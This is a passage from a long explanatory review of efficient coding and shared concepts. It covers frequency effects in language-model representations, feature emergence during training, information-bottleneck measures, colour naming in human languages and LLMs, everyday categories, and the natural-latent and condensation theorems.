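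The link between frequency and format is strong enough that the researchers could use measurements of the linear maps to estimate how often objects appeared in the training text. For relations they had left out of the fitting, about 70% of the estimates were within a factor of ten of the true count. When they fitted the method to OLMo and applied it to GPT-J, the figure was 65%, compared with 31% for always guessing the average. Some errors were large. The estimate for "Princess Diana" was about 5 times too low when it came from Prince William's entry and 207 times too low when it came from Prince Harry's.

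The researchers studied three models and did not change any frequencies, so common relations might be linear for some reason other than their frequency. They also took the thresholds from the results instead of predicting them.

### When features appear during training

If learning decides which concepts a model represents well, the order in which features appear might be easier to predict than the final set. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) studied this order with a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that reads several versions of a model at once. It gives each feature one strength across all versions but a separate direction in each. If a direction has almost no length, the feature is absent from that version.

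They applied the method to 32 snapshots of two Pythia models, taken over 143,000 training steps. Some features were present in the random starting weights and then faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000 and usually lasted once formed. Before then, the models had mainly learned how often each token occurs and which tokens tend to follow which. This fits the finding that language models learn pairwise statistics before more complex ones.

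After step 1,000, simple features tended to come first. Features that respond to the previous token mostly arose between steps 1,000 and 5,000, while those that recognise a repeated sequence and help the model continue it mostly arose between steps 10,000 and 100,000. But when a language model rated the complexity of 100 features, the ratings had a correlation of only 0.31 with when the features peaked. Complexity accounts for about a tenth of the variation in timing, which is too little to predict when a particular concept will appear.

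Other studies describe a similar progression. Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025), in *The Birth of Knowledge*, report that features in several subject areas emerge at clear thresholds of training time and model size. The early features in *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) include detectors for word fragments such as "-ans" and "-ists".

None of these studies ranks concepts by their frequency in the training text and checks whether the common ones appear first. The crosscoder of Ge and colleagues would bias this test because its objective adds a penalty on features that are active very often, which could hide or distort some of the most common concepts. An ordinary dictionary, in contrast, tends to miss rare concepts.

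### Compression in the whole model

In *Learning Is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) measured the total information a model's activity carries, rather than searching for separate features. They used the information bottleneck, with the preceding text as the input X and the following text as the target Y.

Estimating information in thousands of dimensions is hard, so they used an approximation:

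1. They scaled each activity vector Z to length 1 and compared it with a set of random directions.
2. They turned the similarities into shares that add up to 1, with the largest shares going to the closest directions.
3. They averaged these shares over many tokens and calculated the entropy of the result, which is high when the activity spreads evenly over the directions.
4. They repeated this for each input token separately. The drop in entropy is their estimate of I(X;Z), and the same calculation with output tokens gives I(Y;Z).

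They also ran the calculation with sequences of two, three or four tokens instead of single tokens. Longer contexts occur too rarely to be counted. The researchers say the results are useful for comparing models on the same text but are not the true entropies.

In OLMo2 7B, information about input tokens and information about output tokens both rose early in training. For most of the remaining training, the former slowly fell while the latter held steady. This second phase also appeared in the 32B version, but the 1B version drifted slowly away from the bound. Naftali Tishby and Noga Zaslavsky had predicted both phases for deep networks in 2015, though researchers studying small networks later questioned whether the second is general or necessary.

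Open models from several families ended training close to one another and to the line where I(Y;Z) equals I(X;Z), which Conklin and colleagues call the bound. They note that this line is looser than the true bottleneck limit, which depends on the data and may lie below it. They also suggest that the text before and after a given point has nearly the same distribution once enough context is included. If so, the two quantities would be similar for most codes, and a ratio of one to the other near 1 would be less impressive.

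The researchers then compared 47 models on six benchmarks:

| Measure | Correlation with average performance |
|---|---|
| Information about input tokens | −0.38 |
| Information about output tokens | 0.08 (not significant) |
| Output information divided by input information | 0.52 |
| Information about human preferences | 0.76 |

The last measure is how much information a model's activity contains about whether human raters preferred or rejected a response. It predicted performance better than closeness to the bound did. Post-training could increase it while hardly changing the amount of information about input tokens. The correlation does not show that preference information makes a model better, since more careful training could improve both. The researchers also chose the distinction between preferred and rejected responses themselves and measured it with labelled examples, rather than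 deriving it from the bound.

We cannot tell which concepts a model represents from the fact that it reaches the bound. Suppose a text has two independent properties, its language (English or French) and its tense (past or present), all four combinations are equally common, and the text that follows always keeps both. A model that represents only the language carries 1 bit of information about the input and 1 bit about the output, so its ratio is 1. A model that represents only the tense has the same ratio. Both models reach the bound, but they have no concept in common. Even if a model kept both bits, the ratio would not show how it encodes them, because mutual information does not depend on the format.

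### What a fair forecast would require

A fair test would calculate a ranking of concepts from the training text and fix it before anyone trained the model. The baseline should be a ranking by frequency alone. Efficient coding should instead rank each concept by its frequency multiplied by the number of bits it saves in prediction each time it occurs. For example, a concept that occurs on 1 token in 1,000 and saves 0.1 bits each time saves an average of 0.0001 bits per token. One that occurs on 1 token in 10,000 but saves 2 bits each time saves an average of 0.0002, so it should rank higher even though it is ten times rarer.

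The scoring method must not favour common concepts. Researchers could fit a readout for each concept using the same number of examples and compare it with readouts from an untrained network. They should then edit the model's activity to check that the model uses what the readout finds. A graded score would be better than a yes-or-no one, because a model in strong superposition may represent nearly every concept on the list to some degree. It would also help to train a second model on text in which some concepts are deliberately made rarer, as Benjamin and colleagues did when they shifted the hues in photographs.

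Merullo and colleagues came closest to this design. They took their relations from an existing dataset, counted co-occurrences at each stage of training and treated every relation alike. Researchers could use their thresholds to make advance predictions about new relations in a new model of similar size. The list of candidates would still contain only concepts that someone had thought to name. The components of a co-occurrence matrix could add unnamed candidates, but researchers would need to specify those in advance too, and many would be hard to interpret.

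## Colour names and everyday categories in people and language models

Everyday words provide a list of candidate concepts. But efficient coding can predict that machines will share these human concepts only if the concepts are efficient codes. The best evidence that they are efficient comes from colour names. Languages divide up colours differently, and some use one word for both blue and green, yet similar divisions recur around the world.

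### How close languages come to the optimum

Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution*, argued that languages compress colours into words efficiently by the standard of the information bottleneck. Their main data came from the World Color Survey, in which speakers of 110 languages from non-industrialised societies named 330 colour chips. They also used data from American English.

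In their model, a speaker sees a colour and chooses a word, and a listener uses the word to work out what the speaker had in mind. The speaker perceives colours slightly imprecisely, so the meaning M is a probability distribution over similar colours. A vocabulary's complexity is I(M;W), the information the word W carries about the meaning, and its accuracy is I(W;Y), the information the word gives the listener about the colour Y. As in any information bottleneck, a higher β puts more weight on accuracy. Each value of β has a best vocabulary, and these vocabularies form a curve, called the bound, which marks the highest accuracy a language can reach at each level of complexity.

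An example with three equally common chips, red, green and blue, shows how a tight budget merges two colours. Suppose a speaker who sees the blue chip has blue in mind with probability 0.8 and green with probability 0.2, the reverse holds for the green chip, and nobody confuses red with either colour.

| Vocabulary | Complexity (bits) | Accuracy (bits) | Best of the three if |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word for everything | 0 | 0 | β is below 1 |
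| One word for blue and green, one for red | 0.92 | 0.92 | β is between 1 and 3.6 |
| Three words | 1.58 | 1.10 | β is above 3.6 |

The third word requires 0.67 more bits but adds only 0.19 bits of accuracy, so it is worth having only if accuracy matters a great deal. The full theory also lets speakers name colours inconsistently, which produces blurred boundaries like those between real colour names. In that case, the words for blue and green start to separate at a β of about 2.8. Speakers would use the "wrong" one of the two words about 23% of the time at β = 3 and about 5% of the time at β = 4.

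*Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle* (2018), a workshop paper on the same work, reports results for languages that the researchers left out when estimating the theory's inputs. The average distance from the bound was 0.18, compared with 0.70 for an older theory that measures complexity by counting the common colour terms. The real vocabularies also resembled the calculated ones, with an average dissimilarity of 0.18, compared with 0.47 for the older theory.

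The researchers fitted β separately for each language. The theory therefore predicts which vocabularies are efficient at each level of complexity, but not how complex a particular language's vocabulary will be.

The theory does predict the order in which new colour categories should appear. As β rises, the best vocabulary gains categories at particular values of β, much as reverse water-filling adds components. In 1969 Brent Berlin and Paul Kay proposed that languages start with words for dark and light, then add red, then green and yellow, and then blue. Zaslavsky and colleagues note that the predicted sequence resembles theories of this kind about how languages evolve. The evidence that languages follow the sequence is indirect, because the survey compares different languages instead of following one as it changes.

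### Perception and communicative need

The calculation needs a model of how people see colours. Zaslavsky and colleagues used CIELAB, a three-dimensional space in which the distance between two colours roughly matches how different they look. They represented each chip as a Gaussian distribution in this space, with a width equal to the distance at which people can comfortably tell two colours apart.

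The theory also requires the communicative need for each colour, meaning how often people have reason to talk about it. In the three-chip example, if speakers needed to mention blue nine times as often as green, a separate word for green would be worthwhile only above a β of 4.5. The researchers had no direct measurement of need, so they estimated it from the naming data and averaged the estimates over languages. This is partly circular, since the colour names help determine the needs that are supposed to explain them. Testing the theory on left-out languages guards against overfitting, and using a single set of needs for all languages leaves less room to adjust the theory. Even so, the researchers predicted some languages' colour names from those of other languages, not from measurements of the world.

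Researchers disagree about how much communicative need affects categories. Edward Gibson and colleagues argued in 2017 that colour names reflect how people use colours. In their reply, *Color naming reflects both perceptual structure and communicative need* (2018), Zaslavsky and colleagues argued that perception matters too. Words for snow give clearer evidence that need affects categories, because researchers can compare them with the weather. *Languages Support Efficient Communication about the Environment* reports that languages with a single word for both snow and ice tend to come from warmer countries, where people have less reason to distinguish them.

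Researchers have also found near-optimal systems of container names, animal names, personal pronouns, and grammatical markers such as tense, according to the overview *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026). But the model's inputs are harder to justify in these areas. *On the Optimality of Kinship Naming* (2025) points out that the blur in the colour model has no clear counterpart for relatives. People don't confuse an aunt with a grandmother the way they might confuse two shades of blue.

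### Other explanations of colour names

Colour categories tend to be convex, meaning any shade between two reds is also red. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik found in 2020 that neural networks learn convex categories more easily. So if colour names are efficient, it may be because learners prefer convex categories rather than because people benefit from efficiency.

Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2023), in *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems*, compared several explanations for efficient colour naming in simulations with neural networks. When networks both used their colour words to communicate and taught them to new learners, the vocabularies became efficient and similar to human ones. This result appeared less clearly with communication alone, teaching alone, or a preference for convex categories.

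Another objection is that speakers of the same language have quite different colour vocabularies. *The color communication game* suggests that these differences should make it harder for them to understand each other. Zaslavsky (2020) argued in a conference talk that inconsistent naming can be efficient. This answers only part of the objection, because the model averages the responses of all speakers of a language. It therefore treats two people with different but consistent vocabularies the same as two people who both hesitate between words.

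Real languages also cluster at the simple end of the bound, as Gyevnar, Dagan and colleagues (2022) found when they replicated the model in *Communicative Efficiency or Iconic Learning*. The theory allows much larger vocabularies, so something else must keep languages simple. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021) offer a possible answer in *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*. They trained pairs of networks to play a game in which one had to tell the other which colour it meant. The networks developed vocabularies about as complex and accurate as human ones, so human biology isn't necessary for this, but they did so only when they had to communicate in separate symbols.

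### Colour naming by language models

Imel and Zaslavsky (2025), in *Evolution and Compression in LLMs*, asked 39 language models to choose an English colour term for each of the 330 chips. Most models received each colour as three numbers giving its red, green and blue components, and some could also receive it as an image.

The models varied widely, and many had simpler colour vocabularies than English speakers. Gemini 2.0 and the instruction-trained version of Gemma 3 27B came close to English, but Llama 3.3 70B did not, despite its size. A few models divided the colours more like speakers of little-documented languages in the survey than like English speakers. In Olmo 2 32B, agreement with English rose only slightly during pretraining and improved most during instruction training. Before instruction training, the model may have lacked the categories, or it may have had them but been unable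 to use them to answer the question.

A model could match English just by copying what it has read, so the researchers also tested models with made-up words. They assigned the words to colours at random and showed a model some examples, described only as "features" with labels. The model then labelled all 330 colours, and a sample of its answers became the examples for the next round. Jing Xu and colleagues had done the same with people in 2013, using 20 chains of learners, which drifted from random labels towards vocabularies like those in the survey.

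The four models tested did this too, and typically came near the bound within about four rounds. Gemini 2.0 produced vocabularies across the whole range of complexity found in human languages, while Gemma, Qwen and Llama ended up with simple ones. The researchers then shifted each final vocabulary around the colour wheel, which keeps the categories' shapes but moves their boundaries. This made Gemini's vocabularies significantly less efficient, so their efficiency did not come only from having compact categories. The results for the other three models were less conclusive.

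Imel and Zaslavsky conclude that the models have a human-like bias towards efficient categories. But the models may have recognised the three numbers as colours, since such codes are common online. Two of the study's results suggest this. All the models had trouble matching English when they received CIELAB coordinates, although these reflect human perception better. The researchers also repeated the made-up-word test with circles that differed in size and in the angle of a line inside them. Gemini struggled when the circles were given as pairs of numbers, and developed compact categories only after the researchers showed it pictures. They did not measure how efficient those categories were. So the efficient colour categories may come from what the models have learned about human colours rather than from a general tendency to compress.

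### Everyday categories

Colour is unusual because researchers can measure how similar two colours look. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) studied ordinary categories such as furniture, birds and clothing. They digitised three classic psychology datasets from the 1970s, which cover 1,049 items in 34 categories. The datasets also include people's ratings of typicality, meaning how good an example of its category each item is. For instance, people rate a robin as a more typical bird than a bat.

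The researchers took vectors for these items from more than 40 language models, with up to 72 billion parameters. They used k-means clustering to group the vectors into as many clusters as there were human categories, then compared the clusters with those categories. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models' best layers scored about 0.55 on average. BERT-large, an older model with only 340 million parameters, scored 0.60. The paper gives conflicting figures for the models' input vectors, which represent words before the model has processed any context. The main text gives their average as about 0.45, but the detailed results list no language model above 0.30.

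The models did much worse on typicality. The researchers estimated it by measuring how close each item's vector was to the centre of its category. The rank correlation with human ratings was below 0.2 for most models. Word2vec's was 0.35 to 0.44, higher than nearly all the others.

This may reflect the vectors more than the models' knowledge. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3 70B a few examples of descriptions paired with words, followed by a description of the concept it had to name. They recorded the model's activity as it was about to name the concept.

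| Test | Llama 3 70B in context | FastText word vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with human similarity ratings | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| Items assigned to the right human category | 91% | 78% |
| Agreement with people on the odd one out of three | 52% | 43% |

The model's activity also predicted how people rate items on graded scales, such as the speed of animals, with a median correlation of 0.82. This shows that a model can represent fine distinctions that are hard to read from its input vectors, although these scales are not the same as typicality. On the odd-one-out test, the model still fell well short of the rate at which people agree with one another, which is about 68%. The largest gaps involved colour, followed by texture and shape.

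The probabilities that models assign to sentences also reflect typicality. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025) compared pairs of Italian sentences that each described an item as a type of some category. Models were better at picking out the typical item when there was a larger difference in how readily people thought of the two items.

How well a model learns a category depends on more than how often the category appears in the training text. *LECAT* (2026) found that varied examples improved flexible knowledge of categories, while repeating the same text word for word made it worse. Stronger associations between a category and its features in the training text helped only the larger models.

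### Do models compress harder than people?

Shani and colleagues also concluded that language models compress their concepts more aggressively than people do. They scored each grouping of items by adding

complexity + β × distortion,

where a lower score is better. Complexity is the number of bits that an item's group reveals about which item it is. Sorting eight items into two groups of four gives 1 bit, and sorting them into four pairs gives 2. Distortion is the average squared distance between an item's vector and the centre of its group. The models' clusters consistently scored better than the human categories.

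However, k-means looks for the clusters with the smallest average squared distance to their centres, which is what the distortion term measures. The human datasets contain no distances between items, so the distances used to score human categories also come from the models. With the same number of groups, the human categories could hardly have scored better than the k-means clusters.

For example, suppose a model places a bat at 0, a robin at 1, a whale at 9 and a tuna at 10 on a line. K-means puts the bat with the robin and the whale with the tuna, for a distortion of 0.25. A person who separates mammals from other animals puts the bat with the whale and the robin with the tuna, for a distortion of 20.25. Both groupings have a complexity of 1 bit, so the person's grouping looks far less efficient. It would look better if the distances reflected how the animals reproduce. A fairer test would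 also cluster the items by human similarity judgements and use the distances from those judgements to score the models' clusters.

The result therefore shows that human categories are not the tightest clusters in a model's space, but it does not show that people compress less. Shani and colleagues describe their measure as one perspective among many, and found no significant link between it and performance on a general knowledge test across 13 models (r = −0.20). Conklin and colleagues found a link between compression and performance, but they measured information about the surrounding text, not how tightly a set of nouns clusters.

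### Efficient codes with different costs

Two efficient systems can have different concepts if they face different constraints or use their concepts for different purposes. The vocabularies of warm and cold countries differ in this way, and those of people and machines could too. A machine that reads exact colour codes has no perceptual blur. In the three-chip example, removing the blur lowers the β above which separate words for blue and green are worthwhile from 3.6 to 1. At β = 2, the machine should therefore use two words where a person should use one.

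The purpose of a vocabulary can matter as much as its complexity. *Towards Human-Like Emergent Communication via Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity* distinguishes how useful a word is for a particular task from how well it conveys the speaker's meaning in general. For example, someone sorting ripe tomatoes from unripe ones needs only two colour words, even if they can see many more shades.

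Language models are a special case because they learn to predict what people write. To predict the word "blue", a model has to learn where people divide blue from green, even if it would otherwise divide them elsewhere. Human constraints and needs therefore influence the model through its training text, which could explain why its colour names resemble ours. They need not shape the model's internal features in the same way. The networks of Chaabouni and colleagues developed human-like colour vocabularies because they had to communicate in separate symbols, whereas the layers of a language model pass on continuous activity and can preserve shades that have no name.

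## Theorems on when two learners must share concepts

A language model may name colours as people do because it learned from what people wrote. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, many kinds of mind would arrive at the same concepts even without learning them from one another. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, developed the hypothesis, and he and others have since proved theorems about when two learners must share a concept.

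### The parts of the hypothesis

The hypothesis combines three claims. The first is that the world has low-dimensional summaries, meaning that a few numbers about a complicated system are often enough to predict what matters about it. For example, we can usually predict what a computer will do from the voltages on its chips, ignoring almost everything about the individual electrons. The second is that people use these summaries as concepts, and the third is that other minds will converge on the same ones.

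An argument from efficiency could support the third claim. A mouse fleeing a cat gains nothing from tracking each of the cat's hairs, because their effects fade into noise before they reach the mouse. The cat's position and direction do affect the mouse, and would also affect a bird or a dog. If every learner has limited resources and most details fade in this way, learners should keep roughly the same few facts. But this argument assumes the first claim. If every detail mattered equally, learners could save resources by discarding quite different details. The second claim has to be tested by observation, and efficiency can at most explain it.

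Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, divide the claim of convergence further. One part is that the set of concepts is roughly discrete. A rotating gear has a speed and a temperature, and a learner could track each separately or only a weighted sum of the two. If every weighting were equally good, two learners could have concepts that overlap without matching. The hypothesis requires most learners to track speed and temperature separately.

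### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, studied two learners, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each explains the connection between the parts with a hidden variable, or latent, and these latents may differ. Alice's latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: once we know Λ, X₁ tells us nothing more about X₂. The latent therefore accounts for everything the two parts share.
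- Redundancy: we can work out Λ from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

The temperature of a gas nearly meets both conditions. Measuring any sizeable chunk of the gas gives the temperature, and distant chunks have little else in common.

If Alice's latent Λ is natural and Bob's latent M meets the mediation condition, then M determines Λ. Redundancy means that Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. Mediation means that X₁ and X₂ are independent given M, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. Independent quantities can always be equal only if both are constant, so Λ is constant once M is fixed.

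No other kind of latent has this guarantee. Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent, since each trivially accounts for everything the two share. Bob's latent is therefore sure to determine Alice's, whatever he chooses, only if hers can be recovered from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition. When both learners have natural latents, each latent determines the other.

A natural latent is also an efficient code. When it meets both conditions exactly, its entropy equals I(X₁;X₂), the mutual information between the two parts, and no code can preserve all of X₁'s information about X₂ in fewer bits. Wentworth and Lorell therefore expect a system that predicts one part from another through a narrow channel to represent the natural latent, but they offer this as an intuition, not a theorem.

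### A coin of unknown bias

Suppose a coin's chance of landing heads, its bias, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. We flip the coin in two equal batches. The bias meets the mediation condition exactly, because the batches are independent once we know it. The majority result of the first batch, heads or tails, is a latent that might meet the redundancy condition. The table shows how uncertain we remain about this result after seeing only the second batch.

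| Flips in each batch | Remaining uncertainty (bits) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.77 |
| 101 | 0.18 |
| 1,000 | 0.058 |

With one flip per batch, the second flip matches the first only two-thirds of the time, so redundancy fails. With 1,000 flips, the two majorities usually match unless the bias is very close to one half. Wentworth and Lorell calculated the error for 1,000 flips and showed that the theorem tolerates such errors. Here it guarantees that the bias determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits.

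The majority is not a natural latent, however, because it fails the mediation condition. Two batches of 1,000 flips share about 3.9 bits of information, including whether the coin is slightly or heavily biased, and the majority accounts for less than one bit of that. We could try a more detailed latent by dividing the possible proportions of heads into equal ranges and recording which range the first batch falls into.

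| Latent, from 1,000 flips | Redundancy error (bits) | Mediation error (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 0.06 | 2.9 |
| One of 10 ranges | 0.44 | 1.0 |
| One of 20 ranges | 0.90 | 0.5 |

Finer ranges explain more of what the batches share, but the batches more often give different ranges. With longer batches, the errors become a smaller part of the total, but the trade-off remains because longer batches also share finer details about the bias. If the coin instead came from a bag with only two types, one landing heads 30% of the time and the other 70%, both errors would nearly vanish with 1,000 flips. The theorem therefore suits sharp categories better than continuous quantities. Wentworth and Lorell describe the bias of a die as an approximate natural latent, but two learners who each rounded it could still disagree about the last digit or so.

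### Condensation

A natural latent is a single variable covering one set of parts, but real concepts cover many overlapping sets. In 2025 Sam Eisenstat proposed condensation, a theory that handles many latents at once. The theory scores a code by the number of bits we have to read to answer a question about any subset of the observations.

For example, three friends go together to one of two equally likely restaurants, and each picks one of two dishes at random. Each friend then reports the restaurant and their own dish. One report contains 2 bits. All three together contain 4, because the restaurant is the same in each. The table gives the number of bits we have to read under three codes.

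| Code | One friend's report | Two reports | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything compressed into one block | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Each report stored separately | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Restaurant stored once, each dish separately | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Fewest bits possible | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Plain compression uses only the last column, where the single block does as well as the sorted code. Condensation uses every column, and only the sorted code is optimal in all of them. The sorted code separates the restaurant from the dishes because some questions concern the restaurant and just one dish.

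In general, each latent L_A has a tag A, which lists the observations it helps to reconstruct. We must be able to reconstruct each observation from the latents that list it. To answer a question about a set of observations B, we read every latent whose tag overlaps B. The score is

Σ H(L_A | latents with larger tags that contain A),

where the sum covers the latents we read. The score can never be lower than H(X_B), the entropy of the observations in question, and a perfect condensation reaches this limit for every B. Abram Demski (2025), in a review titled *Condensation*, compares the latents to notebooks at an information desk. A clerk has to fetch every notebook relevant to a visitor's questions, so it pays to put shared background, such as differential equations, in a notebook of its own.

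A perfect score requires that any single observation in a latent's tag be enough to determine that latent. It also requires the latents to be independent, except that each may depend on those with larger tags above it. The restaurant example meets both requirements, since any one report reveals the restaurant and the dishes are chosen independently.

Some data have no perfect condensation. The process in Shai and colleagues' second experiment, where every third bit shows whether the previous two differ, is an example. Any two of these three bits are independent, so a perfect code can't contain a latent shared between them. But if the code stores each bit separately, it has to read 3 bits to answer a question about all three, when 2 would be enough, so it isn't perfect either. The transformer learned this pattern anyway, so a network can learn a pattern for which the theory gives no perfect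 set of concepts.

### When two condensations agree

Eisenstat proved that two perfect condensations of the same observations must correspond. For any tag, each condensation has a group of latents consisting of the latent with that tag and all the latents whose tags contain it. The two groups determine each other.

The larger tags are necessary. Suppose two restaurants each offer one fish dish and one vegetarian dish, but the fish is listed first on one menu and second on the other. One learner could record whether a friend ate fish, and another whether the friend ate the first dish on the menu. Both codes are perfect, but neither fact determines the other unless we also know the restaurant. The theorem therefore guarantees that both learners have the concept of the restaurant, but not that both have the concept of a fish dish.

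Real data rarely allow a perfect score. Suppose 36 points on a plane form four clusters of nine, and the clusters form two pairs. All four clusters have the same shape, which varies from one dataset to the next. A good condensation has one latent for the shape (tagged with all 36 points), one for the centre of each pair (tagged with 18), one for the centre of each cluster (tagged with 9), and one for each point's remaining deviation. By contrast, a code that describes each point given all previous ones is optimal for the whole dataset, but answering a question about the last point requires reading everything before it.

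The clustered code is not quite perfect, because one point does not fully determine its cluster's centre. If the centres are spread ten times as widely as the points around them, seeing one point narrows the centre to about a tenth of its former range in each direction. When a question concerns only that point, the number of extra bits we read equals the remaining uncertainty about the centre.

The approximate version of the theorem allows for such gaps. Information may leak from one latent into its neighbours, so the theorem limits how much uncertainty remains about a latent given a somewhat larger collection of the other learner's latents. In *Research directions in condensation*, Eisenstat (2026) describes a case where this limit is useful, in which every latent can be recovered from any sufficiently large number of observations in its tag, instead of from just one. If the tags also differ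 enough from one another, the two learners' latents match one to one. Otherwise, a small group of the other learner's latents determines each latent.

Two learners' variables may not match one to one, as in the case of a random walk, where a position moves up or down by one unit at each step. One learner could summarise the walk by its position halfway through, then at a point within each half, and so on. Another could split the walk at slightly different times. None of their variables would match exactly, but each learner could estimate any of the other's variables from a few of its own. Eisenstat expects a similar difficulty with visual scenes, where the position of a tree and the positions of its branches are not cleanly separated in scale. He also calls for less artificial examples of data that meet the conditions.

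We can convert natural latents into condensations and vice versa. To turn a natural latent into a condensation, we tag it with all the observations and store what is left of each observation separately. To turn a condensation into a natural latent, we choose a set of observations and collect every latent that contributes to more than one of them. The result meets the mediation condition, but we generally need all but one of the observations to recover it. Wentworth and Lorell used this weaker form of redundancy in a March 2025 draft. In the cluster example, 35 points reveal all four centres almost as well as 36 do, but one point reveals little about the centre of another cluster. The stronger form holds when the latents tagged with the whole set contain everything its members share, as the restaurant does for the three reports.

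### Agents with different goals

In both theories, the learners try to explain the same observations. Agents with different goals might prefer to keep different information, and *Natural Abstraction: Convergent Preferences Over Information Structures* examines when they would prefer to keep the same information. In its basic setup, an agent observes the state of the world and must compress it into one of a limited number of internal signals. It then chooses an action using only that signal, and its reward depends on the state and the action.

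If agents can have any goal, they agree on very little. A theorem by David Blackwell shows that every agent prefers one code to another only if we can produce the second code from the first by merging signals or adding noise. So when two codes sort the states into the same number of groups in different ways, the first is better for some goals and the second is better for others.

Agreement becomes possible when agents act in a shared world and care only about outcomes. Suppose the world has two unrelated properties, one with four equally likely values and the other with five. To get the outcome it wants, an agent must match its action to the current value of either property. Matching the first property works 99% of the time, and matching the second always works.

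| Number of signals | Success if the agent tracks the four-valued property | Success if it tracks the five-valued property |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 99% | 80% |
| 5 | 99% | 100% |

Whatever outcome it wants, every agent should track the first property if it has four signals and the second if it has five. Agents with equal capacity therefore have the same concept, but those with different capacities have concepts that share no information. This differs from reverse water-filling, in which a smaller system's features are a subset of a larger one's.

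In another of the essay's examples, all agents prefer the same code when they have four signals. With between 5 and 13 signals, the best code depends on which outcome an agent wants, and with 14 all agents prefer the same code again. So even if today's networks converged perfectly, much larger ones might not use the same concepts. The essay's author designed these examples to make this point, and *Natural Abstraction* does not show that real environments behave like them.

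The essay also links this question to rate–distortion theory, because each goal defines a different measure of error. Efficiency leads to shared concepts only if the world makes many different errors harmful in the same way.

### From theorems to trained networks

The theorem on natural latents applies to a network only if some part of it meets the mediation condition. If a recurrent network predicts the rest of a text as well as possible, its internal state meets this condition and must therefore determine any natural latent that the past and future share. In a transformer, only the activity at all positions together is guaranteed to hold this information, and so does the original text.

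The theorem guarantees only that the information is present, not that the learner has separated it from everything else. A learner that simply stored X₁ would meet the mediation condition, and its memory would determine the natural latent, but it would not have formed any concept. A limit on capacity would rule out storing everything, but neither theorem includes one. A network with too little capacity may drop rare features, as some of the toy networks did, and it would then no longer account for everything the observations share. The guarantee is therefore least reliable for rare concepts.

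The theorem on natural latents also assumes that both learners have exactly the same distribution over X₁ and X₂, although they may differ in other ways. Trained networks' predictions match only roughly, and small differences add up. If one model's predictions diverge from another's by 0.01 bits per token, the divergence over 1,000 tokens is 10 bits, which is more than many latents contain. The error bounds on mediation and redundancy do not cover this kind of difference. A person and a language model also learn from different observations, so they may not have the same X₁ and X₂.

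Another problem with condensation is that its score penalises looking up parts of a code. Demski finds this retrieval model artificial and points out that it ignores how much computation is needed. A network's layers pass on all their activity at once, and ordinary training does not penalise a network for reading more latents than a question requires. A network could therefore predict well and still have a poor condensation score.

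### The 2023 critique

Chan and colleagues wrote their critique before the theorems of 2025. The main result at the time was Wentworth's telephone theorem, which concerns information passed along a chain of variables, like a message in the children's game of telephone. In the limit of an infinitely long chain, information either disappears or is passed on without further loss.

One of their objections was that real concepts matter at finite distances. Suppose each step in a chain has a 1% chance of flipping a one-bit message. About 0.56 bits of information survive after 10 steps and 0.01 bits after 100, but none survive in the limit of an infinitely long chain. Similarly, the speed of a gear matters to someone a few feet away but not to anyone in another galaxy. Wentworth agreed and said he was already working on finite cases. The later theorem on natural latents applies to finite systems,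 as the coin example shows.

A second objection was that the theory described information but ignored its format. Wentworth agreed too and said that this had become his main focus. The 2025 theorems still do not determine the format, so the invariance of mutual information limits them as well.

*I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) assumes that hidden concepts generate both the preceding text and the next token. Under this assumption, if the data are diverse enough, a language model's activity is approximately a linear function of the logarithms of the concepts' probabilities given the text. This would make the concepts easier to read out, but the result does not identify them.

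Wentworth disputed a third objection, that the result depends on how we divide the world into parts. Suppose two particles are always either both on the left or both on the right. If X₁ and X₂ are their positions, we can work out the side from either one, so that information is redundant. If we instead describe the particles by their centre of mass and the distance between them, we can work out the side only from the centre of mass, and the redundancy disappears.

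Wentworth replied that physical interactions are local, which strongly favours some divisions over others. He argued that no sensible description would combine the states of several distant patches of space into a single variable. One critic answered that physicists use the centre of mass all the time, even for large numbers of particles. Wentworth and Lorell leave the issue open by assuming that the two learners can agree on a division.

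The choice of how to divide the data into parts matters for text. In Karkada and colleagues' account of word embeddings, the time of year explains why seasonal words appear together, so it meets the mediation condition. A single word such as "ski" reveals the time of year only roughly, which violates redundancy. Two long passages from the same seasonal article might each reveal it almost exactly. The time of year could therefore be close to a natural latent for passages even if it isn't one for words, and the theorems don't determine which of these divisions a language model will use.

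The critics also found that the theorems did not prove several central claims: that training or evolution would produce natural abstractions, that the abstractions would be discrete, and that they would be low-dimensional. Wentworth had described the claim about low-dimensional summaries as "basically proven", but he conceded that this was too strong. He also told the critics that his proof of another result, about the mathematical form of the summaries, was wrong, and that he thought the result itself was probably false. Condensation has since made some progress on discreteness, because it divides information into separate latents, but no theorem yet shows that gradient descent finds these latents.

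Finally, Chan and colleagues were concerned that nobody had run a major experiment after more than three years of work on what Wentworth called an empirical hypothesis. Wentworth replied that he had run simple checks on networks trained to recognise handwritten digits. He thought larger experiments risked measuring the wrong thing before the theory's details were settled. The critics thought studies of real networks were already producing relevant evidence.

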